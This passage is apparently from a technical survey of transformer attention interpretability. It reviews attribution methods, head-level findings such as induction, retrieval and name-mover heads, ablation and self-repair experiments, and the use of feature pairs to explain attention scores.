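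Here $R^h$ is the relevance of head $h$'s attention weights, $\nabla A^h$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to those weights, and the plus sign means that negative entries are replaced with zero. Multiplying the tables across layers gives the map, as in rollout. The map now depends on the chosen output and reflects the values and MLP layers, but it still omits negative effects. Both $R^h$ and the gradient refer to the weights after the softmax, so the map does not show which queries and keys produced those weights.

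AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules. Half of the output's relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights. A linear approximation of the softmax passes the weights' half back to the scores:

$$R(s_j) = s_j \Big( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_m R(a_m) \Big)$$

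The score's relevance is then split equally between the query and the key. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) notes that an efficient version needs only one backward pass with modified rules.

Under the softmax rule, a score of zero receives no relevance, even if changing it would strongly affect the output. This happens to the third token in the three-token example, where the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the relevance to distribute is the first component of the output, 0.427. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the weights and the output unchanged but raises the third score's relevance to 1.61. The softmax step also receives 0.21 but passes a total of −0.27 back to the scores, so it does not conserve relevance among them. The constant term in the linear approximation accounts for the difference.

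You et al. identified a related problem with products. Equal splitting makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function stays the same. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, it gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first.

They also tested CP-LRP, an older variant that holds the attention pattern fixed and sends all relevance through the values. They compared each method with leave-one-out scores in BERT. The table gives each method's correlation with those scores and a separation measure, which is higher when removing the supposedly important tokens does more damage than removing the others.

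| Method | Short reviews (SST): correlation | SST: separation | Long reviews (IMDB): correlation | IMDB: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Both relevance methods did much better than rollout. Freezing the pattern more than doubled the correlation on short reviews, mostly because of the middle and later layers, but made little difference on long ones. A linear approximation of the softmax can be badly wrong about a change as large as removing a token, and on short reviews it matched the leave-one-out scores less well than leaving the softmax out. The improvement from freezing therefore doesn't mean that queries and keys are unimportant in the middle and later layers.

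### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, represent a model's computation as a graph. Each node is a position's vector at some depth, and each edge is a vector that a head, an MLP layer or the residual stream adds to it. If the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ sum to $y$, the importance of $z_j$ is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1\big)$$

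where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. The importances at each node sum to one. In the three-token example, ignoring the residual stream and the output matrix, they are 0.07, 0.26 and 0.67, while the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The algorithm starts at the final vector, keeps only the edges whose importance is above a chosen threshold, and repeats this at each node it reaches. It accounts for values and MLP layers but treats the attention weights as constants, so it can trace what a head moved without explaining why the head attended there. It also never assigns negative importance. If the second token's value in the example were (0, −1), its contribution would oppose the output, but its edge would get an importance of zero.

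Ferrando and Voita tested the method on indirect object identification, a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2, the routes largely contained the heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching, which replaces internal vectors with those from another prompt. Some other heads appeared in almost every route. Most of these disappeared after a comparison with prompts with three different names, so they seem to serve general functions. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

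### Credit through queries and keys

In May 2026, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, introduced UNPACK, which attributes an output through queries and keys as well as values. The method relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If the vector at position $j$ is a sum of parts $c_1, c_2, \dots$ from earlier components, the attention score is a sum too:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, c_m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

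Each term measures how much one earlier component contributed to the match through the key. Splitting the query while holding the key fixed gives each component's contribution through the query.

UNPACK starts with how much each head and MLP layer directly raised or lowered the target's logit. It first divides a head's credit among the positions the head attended to, using the attention weights and, in the first step, the values' effects on the target. It then divides each position's share among the earlier components that contributed to its attention score, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the input embeddings. One version traces credit only through the keys, and another splits it equally among the query, key and value. UNPACK handles MLP layers similarly, treating each neuron like a position.

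The method therefore uses the softmax's inputs and outputs without differentiating the softmax itself. Credit can be negative. The total stays the same except where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because there the method sets a lower limit on the denominator to prevent enormous shares.

On 100 prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", UNPACK gave "Alice" the most credit 97 per cent of the time in GPT-2. This is weak evidence by itself, because any method that detects copying would highlight the name that matches the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two mentions of "Bob". GPT-2 is known to use the second mention to detect the repetition and suppress "Bob" as an answer. The first mention kept strong credit while the second lost it, and control prompts with three different names did not show this pattern. The result held in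 five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, all of these tests used one artificial task. The equal split between query, key and value is also a design choice, like the equal mixture in rollout.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

The methods so far derive their rules from a model's equations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead introduces AT2, a method that learns from experiments how to combine the weights. AT2 was designed for tasks such as context attribution, which means finding which parts of a supplied text influenced a model's response. A part counts as influential if removing it makes the same response much less likely.

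One can directly measure how much each part of the input affects a response by removing random sets of sentences or tokens, recording the probability of the response each time, and fitting a linear model. The coefficient of each part is its attribution. This works well but requires at least 32 extra runs of the language model for every new response.

AT2 moves that expense to a training stage. For each head $h$ in the model, let $\bar{a}_h(p)$ be the total weight that the head gives to the tokens of part $p$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The attribution of $p$ is

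$$\tau(p) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar{a}_h(p)$$

with one learned coefficient $\theta_h$ per head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients, and they stay the same for every text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Each removal masked about half of the tokens in every layer and head. They started with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the attention weights, then adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the summed attributions of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of the response.

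#### Two measures and the results

The first evaluation measure, the top-5 drop, is how much the response's log-probability falls when the five parts with the highest attributions are removed. If the response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is 2.3. The second, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests all the attributions together. Many random sets of parts are removed, and the result of each removal is predicted by adding up the attributions of the remaining parts. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities.

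Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles and answered questions about documents. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, the researchers traced responses back to the model's own intermediate reasoning. AT2 outperformed both averaged attention and gradients throughout. It performed about as well as the direct method with many removals per example; the numbers of removals tested included 32, 64, 128 and 256. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

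After training, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward run of the model and less than an eighth of the time of one backward run, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. The 64,000 training runs are offset after about 2,000 responses if the alternative is 32 removals per response, or after about 250 responses if it is 256 removals.

#### Why averaging fails on Phi-3.5-mini

Averaged attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model answered a question about an American football match and added that a kicker had scored field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the source text, but heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads ranked a seemingly arbitrary token highest. AT2 highlighted the relevant words, much as the direct method did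 with 256 removals.

Averaging attention weights across heads gives each head the same importance, whether or not its weights are informative. Suppose 5 heads out of 100 each give a relevant token a weight of 0.30, and the other 95 each give an irrelevant token 0.05. The relevant token's average is 0.015 and the irrelevant token's is 0.048. Leaving the 95 heads out of the average corrects the ranking.

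The learned coefficients may explain why Phi-3.5-mini was so difficult. Its large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while those of the other two models were spread more evenly. Averaging would then mix a fairly small group of useful heads with many others, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. The finding fits research on retrieval heads, which copy information from the context.

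A coefficient can also compensate for a head whose value vectors are generally short or whose output has little effect. But the coefficient is the same for every token, so it cannot correct for a single token with an unusually short value vector.

#### A comparison on images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, April 2026) applied the same idea to image regions in four reasoning models. The table gives average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on five kinds of task.

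| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| One learned coefficient per head | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Learned coefficients matched the best alternatives in a small fraction of the time. The absolute LDS values are hard to interpret, because random attributions scored 0.31 when they should score near zero, but the gap between averaged and learned attention is clearly large.

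Transfer between tasks was weaker than in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. Coefficients trained on one kind of task scored 0.70 to 0.74 on that task and 0.53 to 0.65 on others. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the problem. AT2's general training set included summaries and questions about documents, which may explain why AT2 transferred better.

### Removal as the standard

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, argues that every method relies on assumptions. Each has to specify what it means for an input to be absent, or which quantity the attributions should conserve. These choices can conflict. In You and colleagues' example, the product 2 × 3 × 4, setting any one factor to zero removes all 24, so the three removal effects sum to 72, while relevance propagation distributes only 24.

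Even two removal tests can disagree. Suppose either of two passages is enough to give the answer. Removing one at a time has no effect, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. Random removal sometimes takes away both, so a linear fit gives each passage half the credit. Scores also depend on how text is removed, as Basu and Chakraborty's results for deletion and replacement showed. AT2 masks tokens, which can produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training.

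AT2 also learns from random removals, and the LDS tests it with more of them. Success on new texts shows that AT2 generalises, but not that removal is the right definition of influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues provide some different evidence using HotpotQA, where each question requires two of several passages. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the models' answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 removals per example.

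Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, argue that measuring a passage's influence by removing it underestimates that influence when the model already knows the content. If a model has memorised a fact, deleting a passage that states it may not change the answer. They tested this by fine-tuning three language models on cybersecurity documents and comparing attributions before and after, using four existing methods, including ContextCite, the direct method that AT2 is meant to match. Agreement between the rankings from before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

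They also proposed a measure based on whether the model answers correctly. It is high if the top-ranked passages are enough to answer a question and the model does worse without them. For Llama 3 8B with one passage selected, ContextCite scored 0.38 and TracLLM, another removal method, scored 0.61. On a different question-answering dataset, ContextCite had the higher LDS, 0.97 to TracLLM's 0.64. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differ, but it supports their argument that likelihood tests favour methods designed around the same kind of removal.

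However, a change in ranking after fine-tuning may be correct under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, because the fine-tuned model may depend less on the passage. Trinh and colleagues want a passage to receive credit for supporting a correct answer even if the model could have answered without it. A low removal score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to tell passages with learned content from passages with new content, none was more than 52 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

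## What do attention patterns reveal about the job of a head?

The coefficients in AT2 indicate which heads have informative weights, but not what those heads do. Many heads attend in a consistent way, for example from each object to its verb, which suggests what their job might be. But an attention pattern doesn't show what information a head passes on or whether later layers use it. Researchers therefore test hypotheses about a head's job by changing the head or its input and measuring the effect.

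### Heads that follow grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a simple grammar classifier. For each word in a collection of newspaper sentences, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. They checked these predictions against the sentences' annotated grammatical relations and compared the results with a baseline that always picks the word at one fixed distance. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

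| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The direct-object head clearly does more than attend at a fixed distance, but the best head for noun modifiers does not. Each row gives the best of 144 heads, so a small lead over the baseline could be luck. No single head did well on grammar overall. A classifier that combined all the heads' weights with word embeddings found the right grammatical link for 77 per cent of words, so the information is spread over many heads.

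In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) also found heads that track particular types of syntactic dependency, but no single head that tracks them all. They warned that attention weights may not reveal much of the grammar that BERT-style models have learned.

The direct-object head also has a default behaviour. Words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator marker, which serves as a sink.

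### Pruning heads from trained models

A match with grammar does not show that a model needs the head. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested this on translation models with 48 encoder heads. They identified three jobs among the heads that relevance propagation ranked highest:

- **Positional heads** give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time.
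- **Syntactic heads** find a grammatical relation at least 10 per cent more accurately than a fixed distance does.
- **A rare-word head** in the first layer attends to the least frequent words in the sentence.

They then multiplied each head's output by a trainable gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which gradually switched heads off. In an English-to-Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. Heads with recognisable jobs were removed last, and a model with 17 heads left still had heads doing each of those jobs.

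This is good evidence that the jobs matter for translation, but weaker evidence that the other heads did nothing in the original model, because the encoder kept training during pruning and could adapt. For example, some positional heads began to track grammar as well.

A head that can be removed on its own with little effect may still be needed when other heads are removed too. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In a translation model with 96 encoder heads, removing a single head changed the BLEU score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score went up. When they removed many heads together, starting with the least important, performance dropped sharply after about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads or 40 per cent of BERT's were gone.

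### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-understood example of a head with a specific job. They continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorin Pell, and each name is one token. When "Zorin" appears again, two heads in different layers make "Pell" more likely as the next token:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Pell" to "Zorin" and adds information about "Zorin" to the residual stream at "Pell".
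2. At the second "Zorin", the induction head's query matches the key at "Pell", because that key now contains the information that "Zorin" came just before.
3. The induction head attends to "Pell", and its OV circuit copies the token, which raises the logit of "Pell".

If we leave out everything else in the residual stream, the induction head's score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\left(x_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}\right)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

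where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the OV circuit of the previous-token head. The term with $x_{j-1}$ is large when the current token is the same as the token before position $j$. In a model with only one attention layer, that term does not exist, so the head cannot match on what came before a token. Induction heads accordingly appear in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

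*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the sequence is random, the model can't rely on having memorised a common phrase. The definition covers both the QK and OV circuits because a head could attend to the right token without copying it.

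Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens rather than identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They studied 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved suddenly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

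### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In-context learning more often means performing a new task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examines whether induction heads are also responsible for this ability. It compares them with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs represent the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

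Induction heads are identified from their attention patterns alone, but identifying FV heads requires an intervention. A head's induction score is the average weight it gives to the correct token in a repeated random sequence. To measure the FV score, Yin and Steinhardt averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The FV score is how much this replacement raised the probability of the correct answer.

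The top 2 per cent of heads on each score hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. But in most models, the FV heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the induction heads had similarly high FV scores. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some heads with high FV scores.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top FV heads, then removed FV heads while keeping the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy on few-example tasks about as little as removing random heads did, while removing FV heads lowered it substantially. This gap was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

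This comparison somewhat favours the FV heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-example tasks. But the evaluation used different tasks, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The result also does not contradict the findings of Olsson and colleagues, who measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that difference more than removing FV heads did.

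Induction heads may still help a model learn the FV mechanism. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while FV heads appeared after about 16,000. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, so a head's job can change. However, no induction head had started as an FV head.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts from long texts. They inserted a sentence (the "needle") into an unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model generates that token, the head's largest weight is on the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens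 scores 0.9.

Each head's score was an average over about 600 tests per model. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Chat models and versions trained for longer texts had mostly the same retrieval heads as their base models. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this detection rule.

The score shows only that attention and output coincide, so Wu and colleagues also disabled the heads. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, reduced the models' needle-test scores to below 50, while disabling random heads lowered them much less. When only a few of the strongest heads were disabled, weaker heads still retrieved part of the needle, so the models gave incomplete answers. When more were disabled, the models made up fluent but false answers.

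In Mistral 7B, disabling retrieval heads also harmed step-by-step reasoning and question answering about news articles. It had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. The detection rule counts only literal copying, so a head that retrieves information for a paraphrase could score zero.

### Ablation, blocking and patching

Researchers can remove a head's contribution in several ways, which can give different results. Suppose a head adds 5 to one component of the residual stream on every text, plus 1 or −1 depending on which name it has found. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which removes the signal about the name but also the constant 5 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which removes the signal and keeps the 5. Resample ablation uses the head's output from another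 text, so later layers receive a realistic but unrelated value.

Comparing the chosen heads with random ones helps show whether the choice of heads matters. For example, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets the outputs of the most induction-like heads to zero and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. Zeroing the outputs leaves the chosen heads' queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.

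Blocking attention is more selective, because it removes the connection between two positions and leaves the rest of the head working. The usual method is to set one attention score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. This also strengthens the remaining connections: in the three-token example, blocking the third token raises the other two weights from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.731 and 0.269, and the output becomes (0.073, 0.269). Setting the weight to zero after the softmax instead leaves the other weights unchanged and gives an output of (0.067, 0.245). Even if we block a connection in every head, information can still travel between the two positions through another one.

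Patching in a vector from another prompt is most informative when the two prompts differ in only one respect, because the effect on the output then shows whether the vector carried information about that difference. Path patching changes the vector only for a chosen recipient, such as the queries of one later head, while other heads receive the original.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, averages 3.56. The circuit they found contains 26 heads of seven kinds.

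| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Provide the same signal |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
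| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Replace the name movers if they are removed |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching each head's direct path to the logits with its output from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them gave an average attention weight of 0.59 to the correct name, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To test this, the researchers passed the residual stream vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and on to the logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

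The negative name movers have attention patterns similar to those of the name movers, but their OV circuits lower the logit of the attended name. Someone who saw only the patterns would conclude that both kinds of head do the same job, although they have opposite effects. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

They next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They identified four S-inhibition heads by patching the paths from other heads into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

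The induction heads have their usual attention pattern here but a different function. Their output gives later heads the position of the first "John" rather than predicting that "went" will follow "John" again. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads together, changing the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

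If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it more likely to give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. GPT-2 did this in 0.7 per cent of the original sentences and in 23.4 per cent of cases when the sentence "Mary had a good day" was added. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

However, the circuit is an incomplete explanation. It kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when everything outside it was mean-ablated. But a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, leaving their logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

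### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup name movers took over. Researchers call this self-repair. Edin and colleagues described a similar effect, attention self-repair, which happens between tokens in one softmax rather than between components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds directly to the logit of the correct next token, with the drop in that logit after resample ablation. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads in models from several families, and identified two mechanisms besides backup heads.

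One is normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the denominators before and after the ablation, and the later layers do not change, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

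Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 is removed, and the normalisation denominator shrinks from $S$ to $S'$, with $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other head compensates for the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

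In the other mechanism, MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier heads have added. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers compensate for a removed attention layer even in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that a later head does it only if no earlier one has. They note that backup name movers also move names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so "backup" describes their role in one task.

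Because of self-repair, ablation usually understates what a head contributes when the model is intact. The heads that Michel and colleagues removed without harm may still have been contributing to the model's predictions. There is no simple correction, because the amount of repair varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeds the original effect, so that removing a helpful head improves the prediction. Rushing and Nanda still consider ablation useful for finding a circuit's main heads, since repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream vector most, or holding the normalisation denominators fixed.

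### HeadVis and behaviour on ordinary text

Researchers studied the heads in the indirect-object circuit on sentences built from 15 templates. HeadVis, a visualisation tool that Anthropic released in May 2026, lets researchers examine a head on a broad sample of text. It shows the examples on which the head is most active, and can attribute an attention score to features at the two positions. Luger and colleagues used it to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, and concluded that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what researchers would infer from a narrow task.

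#### A head with three jobs

One head was already known to help the model track line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one, and earlier heads that count characters help it compute the line's length. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head also does two unrelated things. It attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them.

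To check whether these are separate behaviours, they collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the strongest effect. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. Heads with several unrelated jobs are called polysemantic.

An analyst can easily misjudge the limits of a behaviour. When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The examples had suggested that it responds to all of these years, which the tokenizer splits in the same way. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had revealed the limit.

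#### A head with a broader job than expected

Earlier research had concluded that another head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model was about to name a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. In each case, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied that content.

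Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, and principal component analysis found no clusters. They are not certain, because they examined only a few examples in detail and could not state the behaviour precisely enough to test it on every text.

#### A head that attends to the odd one out

The third head mostly attends between places and people, but its pattern was hard to interpret. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head avoids attending between items that belong together.

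To test the idea, the researchers generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

The query and key vectors show how this happens. With the averages subtracted, the cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

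The head was less predictable on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added information about Zambia to the "a" position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as the hypothesis predicts. But the median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight. Other examples did not involve places.

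The experiments with years, cities and countries changed the text and measured attention. They are good evidence about what makes these heads attend, but they do not measure how much the model's predictions depend on those heads. The case studies also cover only a few heads in one model, so they cannot show how common each kind of mismatch is.

### Is the head the right unit?

Several heads may also share one job. In the 2025 report *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for behaviours spread across heads in an 18-layer transformer. They trained multi-token transcoders, networks that reproduce a layer's output as a sum of features. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a fixed combination of the patterns of the layer's heads.

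They compared this design with one in which each feature could use only a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues considered this moderate evidence that behaviours are spread over several heads. However, features that can combine heads are more flexible, so we should expect them to have some advantage.

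They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. They chose those layers because both contained clear induction heads, so two arbitrary layers might have less in common. They describe all these results as preliminary.

A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some behaviours are spread across heads, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. Heads that cooperate do not qualify if each has an understandable job of its own, so the indirect-object circuit is not an example.

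A polysemantic head can do all its jobs without sharing them with other heads. An MLP neuron adds to the residual stream in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. A head can write in many directions, so it can use a different one for each job. Luger and colleagues propose testing this by splitting the line-width head into three artificial heads, one per behaviour, and checking whether together they reproduce its output.

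Multi-token transcoders can separate jobs within a head and combine work shared between heads. But they build their attention patterns from the ones the model has already computed, so they cannot explain why its heads attend where they do.

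## Why did a head attend to one token and not another?

A head's attention pattern is computed from its attention scores, so explaining the pattern requires explaining the scores. Anthropic's attribution graphs did not initially include that explanation.

### What attribution graphs left out

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs from about a hundred active features per token. The nodes are mainly these features, along with the input tokens and the output logits. Each edge shows how much one node directly raised or lowered another. The researchers froze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators so that these amounts would add up exactly.

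An edge between two positions therefore shows what the heads moved, but not why they attended there. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that this token mattered because it followed "Aunt". In another prompt, the model must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the question and the tokens after it, but omits the step in which the model selected 1945.

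Freezing the patterns can also make a word look irrelevant. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph omits. They found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

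### Writing a score as a sum over pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues introduced QK attribution to explain attention scores. A score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query's residual stream vector when the key's vector is fixed, and vice versa. If both vectors are sums, we can therefore expand the score into a sum with one term for each pair of query and key components.

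A sparse autoencoder provides the sums. It approximates the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_m f_{im}\, g_m + b + e_i$$

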